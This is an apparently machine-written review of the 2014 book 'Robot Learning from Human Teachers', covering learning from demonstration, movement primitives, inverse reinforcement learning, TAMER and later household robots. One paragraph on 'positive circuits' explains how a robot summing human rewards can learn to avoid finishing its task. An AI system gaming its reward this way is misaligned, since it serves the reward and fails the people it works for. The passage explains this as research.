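# Robot Learning from Human Teachers, the 2014 book by Sonia Chernova and Andrea Thomaz

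## What the book is and why it starts from the teacher

*Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, by Sonia Chernova and Andrea Thomaz (2014), is a short introduction to Learning from Demonstration (LfD), the branch of robotics in which a robot learns how to behave from examples a person gives it. Morgan and Claypool published it as number 28 in the series Synthesis Lectures on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. It has eight chapters and 81 pages of main text, plus a bibliography of 274 entries. Chernova was then an assistant professor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, where she directed a lab on robot autonomy and interactive learning. Thomaz was an associate professor at Georgia Tech, where she directed the Socially Intelligent Machines lab. They wrote the book for AI researchers who want to build LfD systems, or to learn how people can interact with such systems and how to test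 them.

In the book, a *state* is the robot's description of its situation at a given moment, such as the angles of its joints or the positions of the cups on a table, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A teacher can't demonstrate every state, so the policy must also give sensible actions for states that were not demonstrated. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the robot is doing. For example, a robot moving to a target might get +1 for arriving, −1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. A *skill* is a single motion, such as pouring, while a *task* combines ready-made actions, as setting a table does, though Chernova and Thomaz acknowledge that the distinction is not firm. They use learning from demonstration (LfD) as the name for the whole field, because researchers had about ten other names for it, including programming by demonstration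 and behavioural cloning, and used them inconsistently.

### The household argument

A robot vacuum cleaner needs little more than a flat floor, which nearly every house has, so the owner can press a button marked Clean and the machine mostly does its job. Chernova and Thomaz then imagine a house-cleaning robot with the same button, working in a kitchen. It has to load the dishwasher, throw out the rubbish and put clean things away, but the rules and the places where things belong differ from house to house. In one family, the knife with the red handle must stay out of the dishwasher because it rusts. No manufacturer can program all this in beforehand and most owners cannot program, so the owner needs some natural way to teach the robot.

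It is hard to dispute that the robot needs someone to teach it the rule about the knife. But it does not follow that the owner should teach the rule by demonstration, since it is easier to say than to show. Chernova and Thomaz count speech and corrections as teaching, so this objection does little harm to their argument, but the scenario supports teachable robots in general rather than demonstration in particular. *Robot Learning from Humans in Everyday Life Scenarios* (Hirschmanner, 2022) retells the scenario, and Chai, Cakmak and Sidner built a similar one around Mia, a new home robot that cannot do many of one family's chores out of the box.

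The household argument doesn't apply to every use of LfD. Chernova and Thomaz note that some techniques serve experts. For instance, engineers may understand a machine's physics too poorly to write a controller, but a trained operator can show what to do. Chernova and Thomaz mention manufacturing and the military as areas for expert use.

Where the teacher is a novice, ordinary machine learning fits badly, since people run out of patience and contradict themselves. It also leaves open who does what. The authors list four decisions:

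- **Data.** The examples have to resemble the situations the robot will meet later. Can the teacher judge what to include, or should the robot choose, or at least influence the choice?
- **Features.** Somebody must decide which properties of the scene matter (where the plate is, say, and not its colour), because irrelevant ones slow learning down. Who does this for a new task?
- **Reward.** How can a teacher express a goal as a score that represents the task accurately?
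- **Subtasks.** Splitting a task into parts often speeds learning. Does the teacher split it or does the robot, and can the robot guide the teacher's choices?

An engineer in a laboratory usually settles all four before training begins. The book starts from the teacher rather than the algorithm because there is no engineer in the kitchen to do this.

The chapters follow a pipeline, which the authors themselves call an oversimplification. Chapter 2 is about the human teacher and chapter 3 about ways of giving demonstrations. From these the robot derives a policy, either for a skill (chapter 4) or for a task (chapter 5). Chapter 6 bends the line into a loop, in which teacher and robot refine the first result. Chapter 7 covers evaluation with users, and chapter 8 future work. (The abstract has refinement and evaluation as chapters 7 and 8, which is a slip.)

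### What children get from adults

Chapter 2 briefly surveys psychology, mostly *situated learning*, the study of how a child's social world contributes to the child's development. In section 2.4, at the end of the chapter, Chernova and Thomaz turn the findings into questions for the designer.

When a parent and a small child first look at a picture book together, the parent asks the questions and answers them too. Later, the parent waits for the child to answer. Psychologists call this *scaffolding*. The adult divides a new skill into manageable steps and gives enough support for the child to do what it could not do alone. But an instructor who always steps in may keep the learner from learning to catch errors. The corresponding question for a robot is how it can learn a complex task in simpler parts and reuse those parts in new settings.

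Adults also direct a child's attention by holding an object close to the child's face, putting things within reach, or looking at what matters. Chernova and Thomaz compare this to feature selection, and ask how the robot and its user could each direct the other's attention. Some ways of teaching children don't transfer to robots. For example, adults exaggerate the important part of a movement, and a robot that copies demonstrations faithfully would copy the exaggeration too.

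A teacher also needs to know what the learner has understood, which a child shows through looks, gestures and noises. A robot's *transparency* is how well its teacher can tell what it has and has not learned. Chernova and Thomaz leave open whether a robot should show this as a person would, or whether a screen would work as well or better.

Children also ask questions, at first by experimenting. Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed two- to four-year-olds a machine that made a sound when certain objects were near it, and the children efficiently worked out which objects set it off. In tutoring research, Graesser and Person found that the quality of students' questions and the completeness of their answers best predicted exam results, while their replies to "did you get that" did not correlate with performance. A robot that only nods would therefore tell its teacher very little. The designer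 has to decide which questions the robot should ask and how a person can answer in a form the robot can use. Chapter 6 returns to this problem.

Section 2.4 adds three more general choices, about whether the robot should read or display social cues at all, whether it needs its own motivation to learn, and whether it learns during the session or in one batch afterwards. LfD depends on human teachers, yet Chernova and Thomaz acknowledge that the field "has not focused much attention on the interactivity" of its systems. Researchers typically collected all the demonstrations first and ran the algorithm later, including in much of the work in chapters 4 and 5. Many of the systems in the book therefore could not take part in the kind of teaching that chapter 2 describes. The complaint about interactivity is still current. In *The Challenges of Human-Centered AI and Robotics*, a 2026 invited talk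 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the speaker called human-robot interaction an afterthought in the present investment in humanoids.

A harder problem with the comparison to children is that a child turns an adult's hints into strategies of its own. Chernova and Thomaz call this *meta-learning* and regard it as the key to why such help works in people. A robot without it might learn much less from a good teacher, so the case for social learning in robots needs evidence from robots.

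### Four ways to learn by watching

Suppose a girl watches her father twist the lid off a jar to get at the biscuits. Chernova and Thomaz distinguish four things she might take from it. In *stimulus enhancement*, the jar now interests her, so she goes to it and shakes it or bangs it on the floor. In *emulation*, she has seen that the jar can be opened and opens it her own way, perhaps by prising the lid off with a spoon. In *mimicking*, she copies the twist without knowing what it is for, may twist a ball just as readily, and learns later what twisting does. In *imitation*, she copies the twist in order to open the jar.

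Robotics had dealt mostly with imitation. In *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning*, Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) tested whether other forms of social learning are also useful. They simulated a robot that had to learn which actions on which objects make a sound. It could try only 28 of the 576 combinations of 24 objects and 24 variants of poking and grasping. Every colour, size, shape and action setting had a salience between 0 and 1, and the robot always performed the most salient action on the most salient object.

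The mechanisms differed only in how a partner robot's behaviour changed these numbers. Under stimulus enhancement, when the partner handled a green object, green gained 0.2 and each other colour lost 0.1. Emulation made the same change only if the partner had produced a sound, and otherwise reset the values at random. Mimicking changed the values for actions, and imitation changed both. The researchers then trained a classifier on the 28 results and measured its recall, the share of all sound-making combinations it recognised. They ran each condition 200 times.

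The best mechanism depended on whether few objects or few actions could make a sound. When few objects could, stimulus enhancement and emulation still worked well but mimicking did worse. When few actions could, the reverse was true. A small test on physical robots, with five runs per condition, showed the same pattern. When half the objects but only about 3% of the actions could make a sound, mimicking reached 100% recall and stimulus enhancement 0%. When half the actions and a quarter of the objects could, stimulus enhancement led mimicking 86% to 60%.

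Cakmak and colleagues advise against building in imitation alone, even though it had high recall throughout when the partner shared the learner's goal. Imitation requires a full demonstration and a body that can repeat it. A learner that imitated also encountered so few failures that its classifier predicted sound far too often.

The best strategy also depended on the partner's behaviour. If the partner was busy with something else, the learner did better to copy only what had led to a sound. But if the partner was a teacher who mostly showed the right action on the wrong object, or the wrong action on the right object, the learner did better to copy blindly, because waiting for a sound meant ignoring useful demonstrations. Where objects that made sounds were common, a robot exploring alone did about as well as one with a partner.

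These are good grounds for treating the four mechanisms as different tools, but we can learn little from them about people, because the partner was a robot with the same body as the learner and the simulator gave the learner perfect information about everything the partner did. The researchers left human partners for later work.

### What people do with a robot pupil

A year earlier, in 2009, Thomaz and Cakmak had compared two ways of presenting objects to a robot in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*. The robot, Junior, was a ten-inch torso with a webcam for a head, and it could poke or grasp objects. It had five to learn about: a cube, a longer block, a box with a lid and two balls. In the systematic condition, the researchers moved each object along a five-inch line in quarter-inch steps, in several orientations, for 756 trials in all. In the social condition, 14 people from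 the campus placed the objects however they liked and stopped when they liked.

People teaching the robot, Junior, showed it fewer cases in which nothing happened than even sampling would, and about twice the share of rare effects, such as the ball rolling or the box opening. They gave more examples of objects that could do more things. They also stayed with one object until something worked, and 85% of these runs ended in a success, compared with 70% of examples overall. One participant noticed that when a ball was in front of the open box, Junior would grab the ball and drop it in. The researchers estimated that a systematic search would take roughly 67,000 trials and produce this effect about five times.

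The classifiers' results partly supported this. Those trained on people's examples were better at predicting rolling and opening, and about equal on lifting and moving. But the test sets held equal numbers of successes and failures, which favours balanced training data, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. A student Thomaz mentored repeated the comparison on another robot, Simon, in *Robot affordance learning with human interaction*, and found the human-guided examples only slightly better.

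The 14 participants also missed things, and 29% of them never showed Junior that a poke can tip an object over. Examples from one person generally trained a worse classifier than the pooled examples of all 14, which is a problem for the household argument because one family has to do the teaching. Thomaz and Cakmak suggest several sessions, several teachers, or letting the robot explore by itself as well.

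To test transparency, the researchers had Junior look up at half the participants when it could not centre an object in its view. The timing evidence is weak. People fixed the problem in 11.7 seconds on average with the gaze and 13.6 without it, a difference that was significant only after the researchers dropped an outlier. The behaviour they observed is more persuasive. Everyone in the gaze group noticed the look and responded sensibly, though nobody could say exactly what was wrong, while two people in the other group got stuck and had to ask the experimenter.

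Thomaz and Cakmak also conclude, in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, that robots should both explore and take lessons. They report an experiment with Leonardo, an expressive robot at MIT, and a toy puzzle box. Leonardo worked alone and with nine human teachers, one at a time. It reached its first goal after an average of 3.56 actions with a teacher and 11.2 alone. But it learned more tasks alone, 10.4 against 7.55, including some that no teacher had in mind. None of the teachers concentrated on the hardest of the three goals they were given, making the box play a song.

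Thomaz later centred her research on the people who supply the data. Thomaz (2015), in *Robots learning from human teachers*, described the aim as redesigning algorithms and interfaces to take input from end users instead of machine-learning experts, in homes, factories and hospitals. In a 2019 seminar abstract, posted on Robohub by Payne (2019) in *Andrea Thomaz*, she wrote of breaking down assumptions about what "data" from an average human teacher will be like. By then she had a lab at the University of Texas at Austin and ran Diligent Robotics, whose robot Moxi carries medicines and lab samples in hospitals. The company counted more than 1.25 million deliveries by October 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). For a May 2026 talk at the Fred Hutch cancer centre, *The Robot Teammate*, she emphasised socially aware robots that take routine work off clinical staff, with the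 person more a colleague than a teacher.

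## Choosing how the person demonstrates and what the robot learns

After deciding who will teach the robot, a designer chooses how that person will demonstrate. The main difficulty is that people and robots have different bodies. A robot with cameras and a gripper doesn't see or press as a person does with eyes and hands, so the teacher's states and actions have to be translated into ones the robot can have. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*. Chernova and Thomaz treat it as central to learning from demonstration, and the methods in their third chapter differ mainly in how much of the translation the software has to do.

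| Method | What the teacher does | Correspondence problem | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers the robot with a joystick, a computer or a special suit | Mostly absent, since the robot records its own sensors and movements | Detailed motion on a robot with many joints, such as a humanoid |
| Kinesthetic teaching | Moves the robot's arm by hand | Largely absent, since the arm can reach every recorded pose | The teacher is elsewhere or physically unable to do it, or contact is unsafe |
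| Shadowing | Performs the movement while the robot copies it live | Software maps the teacher's body to the robot's, and the robot records its own copy | Movements that are hard to track |
| Observation | Performs the task while the robot only watches | Software must infer the teacher's actions and find equivalents for the robot | Robots with bodies very unlike ours, or poor sensing |

Kinesthetic teaching is practical in a home because it needs no suit or controller and lets the teacher feel where the arm stops. But it doesn't work for owners who can't push the arm around, including some of the people who would most want a household robot. Someone who doesn't know how the arm bends may also find it easier to do the task themselves while the robot watches.

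When a robot learns by observing a person, more of the work falls to the software. In one project, a person wore a suit that recorded 35 joint movements, and a humanoid robot capable of 30 learned from the recordings to drum and to swing a tennis racket. Suits are accurate, but few people would wear one to teach a kitchen robot. Chernova and Thomaz saw cheap depth cameras, such as Microsoft's Kinect, as a promising alternative.

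Even teleoperation can leave a gap in the data. Suppose the operator steers the robot around a chair outside its camera's view. The recording then contains a swerve with no visible reason, so the robot can't learn when to repeat it. Some researchers therefore let the operator see only what the robot's camera showed.

### Whole movements or keyframes

Even within kinesthetic teaching, the designer has to decide what to record. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared two options in a study of 34 students with no experience in robotics or machine learning. In trajectory mode, the robot Simon recorded the whole movement of its arm. In keyframe mode, it recorded only the positions at which the teacher said "Record frame", and the software joined these with a smooth curve. In each mode, every participant taught one practical skill, such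 as stacking a block or closing a box, and one gesture, such as a salute.

Whole trajectories worked better for the practical skills. Sixteen of the 34 participants succeeded fully with trajectories, and nine with keyframes. Trajectory demonstrations were also shorter, averaging 19 seconds compared with 34 seconds for keyframes. With keyframes, people often recorded where the hand should end up but forgot the positions that would steer it around obstacles. They added those after watching Simon hit something.

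Keyframes did somewhat better for gestures. Two animation experts rated the keyframe versions higher on emphasis, intent and closeness to perfection, though only the difference in closeness to perfection was significant. Moving a seven-jointed arm smoothly by hand is hard, and keyframes leave out the wobbles.

Practice may explain part of the gap in practical skills. Participants could rehearse before recording, and 17 of the keyframe rehearsals involved hardly any movement, compared with four of the trajectory rehearsals. Each practical skill also had a single fixed goal, so we learn little about whether either kind of demonstration carries over to a new position. The best result, 14 full successes among 22 people, came when participants edited a slightly faulty set of keyframes supplied by the researchers, but this condition always came last, when everyone had the most practice.

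Akgun and colleagues later built a mode that combines keyframes and trajectories. "Go here" records a keyframe, and "Like this" starts a trajectory. This seems sensible because scooping needs an exact path, while carrying the scoop to the bowl mostly does not.

### One movement as a spring and a push

Before the robot can turn the recording into a skill, the designer also has to choose what the recorded numbers describe. Joint angles are the easiest to record. But if a cup can stand anywhere on the table, the joint angles may differ considerably between two demonstrations of picking it up, while the path of the hand relative to the cup stays much the same.

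One of the book's two main methods for skills is the *dynamic movement primitive* (DMP). It treats a movement as a damped spring that pulls the hand towards a goal, plus an extra push that gives the path its shape. For one coordinate:

x″ = K(g − x) − Dx′ + f

Here x is the position, x′ the velocity, x″ the acceleration and g the goal. K is the stiffness of the spring, D is the damping and f is the push. If f is zero, the spring simply takes the hand to g. The robot learns f from the demonstration by rearranging the equation:

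f = x″ − K(g − x) + Dx′

Suppose K = 100 and D = 20, which is just enough damping to prevent overshoot, and the goal is at 1. At one moment in the demonstration, the hand is at 0.2, with velocity 0.5 and acceleration 1. Then f = 1 − 80 + 10 = −69. The spring and damper alone would have accelerated the hand by 70, but the teacher accelerated it by only 1, so the push has to hold it back by 69. A large negative f means the teacher was approaching the goal much more gently than the spring would have.

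The software repeats this for every moment and stores the result as a function of a phase s, which decays from 1 towards 0 during the movement:

f(s) = s · Σ ψᵢ(s)wᵢ / Σ ψᵢ(s), with ψᵢ(s) = exp(−hᵢ(s − cᵢ)²)

Each ψᵢ is a bell-shaped curve centred at cᵢ, and hᵢ sets its width. (The online text of the book omits the minus sign in the exponent, without which the curves would grow away from their centres.) The robot learns the weights wᵢ by linear regression. If s was 0.5 at the moment above, the weighted average of the weights should be −138, because −138 × 0.5 = −69. Since s multiplies the whole expression, the push fades out by the end and the spring brings the hand to the goal, however odd the demonstrated path was.

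The goal, g, is a separate number in the equation, so the robot can reuse the movement elsewhere. In 2009, Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, recorded a person grasping a bottle, pouring, withdrawing the bottle and letting go. By changing g, they got their robot arm to pour into cups in other positions. They first had to change an earlier form of the equation, which multiplied f by the distance from start to goal. If a movement ended where it began, that distance was zero and the hand didn't move.

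Copying a demonstration is sometimes not enough for a robot to perform a task reliably. In *Skill learning and task outcome prediction for manipulation*, Pastor, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2011) had a two-armed PR2 robot flip a box upright with chopsticks. Chernova and Thomaz report that the movement primitive learned from one successful demonstration worked in only 3 of 100 attempts. After 35 minutes of reinforcement learning, in which it adjusted the movement by trial and error, the robot succeeded in 172 of 200 attempts.

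People found the task hard too. Willow Garage's *Policy Learning with Pool Shots and Chopsticks* (2010) describes an informal test in which ten people guided the gripper by hand for 20 attempts each and succeeded 15% of the time. So even a poor teacher can give a robot a useful start if the robot can practise. But the researchers had to define how that practice was scored and decide that fingertip pressure readings mattered, and a novice could hardly have done either.

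### Learning from several demonstrations

A DMP usually comes from a single demonstration, so whatever the teacher happened to do becomes the skill. A *Gaussian mixture model* normally uses several, which lets it separate what matters from what varies. Suppose a teacher demonstrates pouring five times. The paths start in different places but all pass through nearly the same point above the cup. The software stretches the recordings in time until they line up, then covers the data with k bell-shaped clouds:

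p(y) = Σ αₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each cloud has a weight αₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance Σₖ, which describes how far the data spread around the centre and in which directions. To move, the robot calculates the expected position at each moment. In one version, Calinon and colleagues weighted the penalty for deviating from these positions by the inverse of the covariance, so the robot stays close to the path where the demonstrations were similar and can deviate more where they differed.

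In its basic form, this method moves the robot's arm according to the time elapsed, without checking where the arm is, so a knock can push it off course. (Later versions add a spring-like pull, much like that of a DMP.) Somebody must also choose the number of clouds and the unit of time, since measuring in seconds or in sample numbers gives different results. Chernova and Thomaz want developers to automate such settings or make them accessible to the user, but a family would probably struggle to choose them.

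### From skills to tasks

In chapter 5 the robot already has its skills and must learn how to combine them. The simplest approach is to learn a mapping from states to actions. Crick and colleagues, for example, let people steer a robot through a maze over the web and trained a decision tree on the nearly 80,000 data points they collected. The robot then repeated the task almost perfectly and could handle some similar mazes. But a mapping doesn't include the purpose of each action.

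A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and a result that holds afterwards. Veeraraghavan and Veloso needed only two demonstrations to teach a humanoid to collect coloured balls in a box, because their plans could include repeated steps. But teachers often have to supply more than the actions, such as the goal of a step or the fact that two steps can come in either order.

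The robot can also learn the objective. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the software looks for a reward, or a cost, that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. In one of the book's examples, the user of an off-road vehicle draws a preferred path on a map. Suppose the straight route crosses 10 metres of mud and the user draws a 14-metre detour over grass. The detour has a lower total cost only if the cost per metre of mud is more than 1.4 times that of grass. The software finds costs that fit and uses them to plan routes in new places. But a single path like this is consistent with mud being 1.5 times as bad as grass or 50 times as bad, so the robot may still choose wrongly when the detour is longer.

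In *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, Niekum, Chitta and colleagues combined movement primitives with a plan. They gave a PR2 eight kinesthetic demonstrations of attaching a leg to a small Ikea table. The robot had to pick up the leg, put its screw end into a hole in the tabletop, change hands and screw it in. Software cut the recordings into segments, grouped similar motions, and built a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of steps with arrows from each step to those that may follow. At each step, the robot picked the recorded example that best matched the present scene, turned it into a DMP, and shifted the goal to the object's current position.

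Similar motions can belong to different steps. A small twist of the wrist during a grasp can look like the twist that tightens the screw. The software therefore split a step in two when its examples followed different earlier steps and also differed in another way, such as what came next.

In ten trials with the leg in new positions, the robot failed every time without this splitting and succeeded seven times with it. In the three failures, the leg was too far away. Niekum and colleagues then added two corrections, which showed the robot how to grasp again after a miss and how to pull a distant leg closer, and it succeeded nine times.

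The nine successes weren't fully autonomous. An operator could move an object or the robot's hand by up to five centimetres, and did so 1.3 times per successful trial on average. The researchers had also designed six of the ten trials to resemble situations covered by the corrections. Further corrections didn't reduce the remaining errors in placing the screw, which seemed to be random.

### What bad demonstrations do

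Chernova and Thomaz distinguish three kinds of error in demonstrations. A teacher may get the job done with unnecessary steps, may be inconsistent (passing an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next), or may do something plainly wrong. The damage depends on the method:

- **Movement primitives.** With a single example, the robot copies a pointless detour and has nothing to compare it with.
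- **Mixture models.** Several examples dilute a detour. But the average of a path on the left and a path on the right can run straight into the obstacle.
- **Mappings.** Inconsistent teaching attaches two actions to one state. With enough data, the right action can outvote a wrong one.
- **Plans.** An unnecessary step may become a required one.
- **Objectives.** A detour around harmless grass looks like evidence that grass is costly.

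Bad demonstrations were usually identified and discarded. Chernova and Thomaz find this unsatisfying because even a failure contains information, and they cite work by Grollman and Billard that used failed attempts to guide the robot's own exploration. For inconsistent teaching, Chernova and Veloso had the robot detect states where the demonstrated actions overlap and choose among them at random. This is right when the robot can go around an obstacle on either side, but it would be a bad idea if one of the actions were a mistake.

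Researchers largely did not know how often novices make such errors. Chernova and Thomaz acknowledge that there had been "little to no testing" of the skill methods with novices, and name one exception, a welding study with three users. This slightly understates the testing, because Akgun and colleagues, including Thomaz, had trained mixture models on demonstrations from 34 novices two years before the book.

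Later work suggests that novices can improve. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 non-experts teach a robot arm tasks such as setting a table and dispensing medicine. Participants had to break each task into parts that the robot could reuse. Over a session of about three hours, they did this better and faster with each new kind of task. After each kind, they watched a video of an expert's solution, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the videos. They also never saw the robot carry out what they had taught it.

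### Large-scale teaching and household robots in 2026

The book's methods mostly learn from a handful of demonstrations. Much current work uses *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. In the book's terms, this is a mapping directly from images to short stretches of motion, so skills and tasks no longer need separate methods. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, scaled such models to more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. Smaller projects still use far more than Niekum's eight demonstrations. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) used 125, collected by teleoperation, for four tabletop tasks.

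Teleoperation suits these models because it avoids the correspondence problem. In *LocoPilot* (2026), one operator steers a mobile robot to collect the data, and the trained model sends the same kind of commands through the same interface at the same rate. Newer methods also work better with inconsistent teachers. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, so it can produce a path to the left or to the right instead of the average of the two. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes it as a way to handle varied behaviour in noisy expert data.

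Even with more data available, improving a model in a new workspace often still requires data from that workspace, as *DREAM* (2026) explains. Collecting this data by teleoperation is costly, so *DREAM* uses a planner to generate the demonstrations in a simulated copy of the workspace instead.

Learning by observation has also returned in a new form. *KnowDemo* (2026) turned videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations and trained a model only on these. A real robot using the model succeeded in 50–70% of 20 trials on tasks such as pushing a door and putting away fruit. It failed when something hid the object or when furniture was far from its position in training.

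Most teachers in this work are not the novices the book had in mind. Li (2025), in a thesis on two-handed teleoperation, describes imitation learning as transferring skills from expert demonstrators and writes that its success depends on high-quality demonstrations. Choosing better teachers is a reasonable way to deal with faulty teaching when building a general model, but it doesn't help a family that wants to teach its own robot.

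Chernova and Thomaz wrote in 2014 that nobody could buy a robot that would clean the house, cook breakfast and do the laundry, then or in the foreseeable future. People can now order a humanoid that looks like one, 1X's NEO. It costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and the first US homes are due to get one in late 2026, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

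NEO's hands have improved quickly. 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026) covers a demonstration by 1X in which NEO tightens a light bulb, builds with Lego and picks a grape. A year earlier, it could handle only large things such as a vacuum cleaner. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could do everyday chores. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO was on sale in October 2026, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

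## Improving what was learned with rewards, corrections and questions

A robot's first attempt at a skill usually has faults, and in a home there is no engineer to fix them. The robot can correct some by practising alone, as the chopsticks robot did. Chapter 6 is mostly about the faults a person helps to correct. The designer has to decide whether the teacher leads, by scoring the robot's actions or stepping in to show it something better, or the robot leads, by working out what it doesn't know and asking.

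### Teachers who can see the learner

Chernova and Thomaz begin with an experiment on whether it helps for teacher and learner to take turns. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), Zang, Tian and colleagues had 20 people teach a program to play a small version of Pac-Man with nine dots and one ghost. Ten taught in a batch, playing 30 games as demonstrations before the program played 60 alone. The other ten played 15 games, let the program practise for 30 games out of sight, and watched it play the last 45. While watching, they could pause the game, rewind to before a mistake and play on from there, up to 15 times.

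The two groups' programs scored about the same until roughly game 60. The interactive group was first significantly ahead at game 63, and was ahead again in the last three games. It got there with less teaching, an average of 24 demonstrations against 30, because the program often played well enough before the teacher had used all 15 corrections. (The book gives 30 for both groups, but for the interactive group that was only the maximum.)

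In interviews, seven of the ten interactive teachers said they had changed their strategy, and their recorded moves confirmed it. Those whose programs played worst after the first 15 games changed their strategy the most. All ten could estimate how well their program played at the end, but only half of the batch teachers could.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the book's account suggests. Zang and colleagues compared the groups game by game, and the difference at game 63 is significant only on a one-sided test. The interactive programs also stopped making random exploratory moves after game 45, while the batch programs apparently continued. Chernova and Thomaz conclude that simply seeing the learner improves a person's demonstrations. But the interactive teachers could also choose where in a game to demonstrate, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of watching from the benefit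 of correcting.

When asked how long they would continue, four of the ten interactive teachers said until the program performed satisfactorily. Zang and colleagues infer that demonstrations are better for reaching a satisfactory result than for perfecting one. According to Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning*, children taught more when their robot pupil made mistakes, though they didn't rate their own teaching any differently. A robot that hides its errors may therefore get less help.

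### Reward as praise and as instruction

Pressing a button marked "good" or "bad" is easier for a novice than guiding a robot's arm. In *shaping*, a person gives the robot rewards as it acts, instead of a programmer writing the reward in advance as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) questioned whether people use such a button the way the algorithms assume.

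*Sophie's Kitchen*, from the MIT Media Lab, describes a computer game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. She has to put a bowl on the table, add flour and eggs, mix them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has more than 10,000 possible states, and many wrong moves, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt. Players could teach Sophie only by sending her rewards between −1 and 1 with a slider. In the study, 17 of 18 participants taught her the task, though the time it took depended heavily on their strategy.

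The difficulty was that players also used reward to tell Sophie what to do next. Suppose she has just put down the spoon, and a player rewards the bowl to mean "now pick that up". A standard algorithm treats every reward as feedback on past actions, so it reinforces putting down the spoon. Players also gave more positive than negative reward overall, and changed how they gave rewards as they better understood how Sophie learned.

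Thomaz and Breazeal then let players give guidance separately from rewards, by clicking on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Her next action then involved that object. Chernova and Thomaz report a gain of up to 50% over reward alone. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 article on the same project, reports 39% fewer actions, but that figure matches a test in which an expert did the training. Guidance worked better in a later version, in which Sophie looked at objects for longer when she was unsure. Players guided her more at those moments and less when she was certain. In another version, she tried to undo actions that had earned a negative reward, and she learned faster.

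### Learning what the trainer would reward

Sophie's software added the player's rewards to those of the game. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the game's reward altogether. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function H(s, a), a prediction of the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

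a = argmax H(s, a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions by adding up all the rewards it expects in future, not just the next one, and usually counts distant rewards a little less. TAMER leaves this sum out because the trainer has already thought about the future. In *Mountain Car*, one of Knox and Stone's tests, a car has to climb out of a valley but is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. If the only signal is a penalty of 1 for each moment that passes, the program has to look far ahead to discover that reversing helps. A person who understands the trick can press "good" as soon as the car reverses.

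A robot that adds up future human rewards can also learn to avoid finishing its task, a problem Knox and Stone call "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Suppose a generous trainer gives an average reward of 0.5 per action, and each later reward counts 99% as much as the one before. A robot that finishes its task in ten actions has an expected total of just under 5, while one that goes round in circles for ever has an expected total of 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50.

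#### Working out what a press was about

People need a moment to react, so the robot may be doing something else by the time they press the button. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions according to the probability that the press was meant for each. A later version for a physical robot assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely.

Suppose the trainer presses "good" at 5.0 seconds. The press then refers to something that happened between 4.2 and 4.8 seconds. If the robot finished turning at 4.4 seconds and then began to move forward, the turn covers 0.2 of those 0.6 seconds and gets a third of the credit. Moving forward gets the other two thirds.

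In the 2009 version, the software blends its predictions in the same proportions before it corrects them. If it predicted 0.3 for the turn and 0.6 for moving forward, the blend is (1/3 × 0.3) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.5. A press worth +1 is 0.5 higher than expected. In the simplest case, with a separate number for each action, the software raises both predictions, and it raises the one for moving forward twice as much.

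#### How well it worked

Nine people used shaping to train TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average, when most other methods had learned little or nothing. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make it play any better. Programs that learned without a person eventually did far better, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Of the 19 people who trained TAMER in Mountain Car, the four with no background in computer science did as well as the rest or slightly better.

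The evidence from a real robot is weaker. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught the robot Nexi five behaviours, such as approaching a marker and stopping at a conversational distance. Knox, who had developed the method, did all the training. Teaching Nexi just to go to the marker took 38.5 minutes. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer and the robot had different information. For example, when the marker left the range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept responding to its last known position. The trainer often didn't realise this, so the researchers added an alarm.

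Choosing only by the next reward also means more work for the trainer, who has to show which action is right in each situation instead of just rewarding the result. Knox and Stone (2014) later got programs to take future human reward into account successfully, partly by letting a task continue after the goal so that reaching it no longer ended the reward.

Trainers may also reward the same action differently over time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, though they hadn't tested this. An owner might praise a robot on Monday for getting a plate anywhere near the rack, but say nothing about the same placement on Friday. If the software treats H as fixed, it may take the silence as a sign that the robot's placing has got worse. TAMER allows for changing standards only by continually updating H. Another approach would be to treat each press as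 feedback on whether the action was better or worse than what the robot usually does at that stage.

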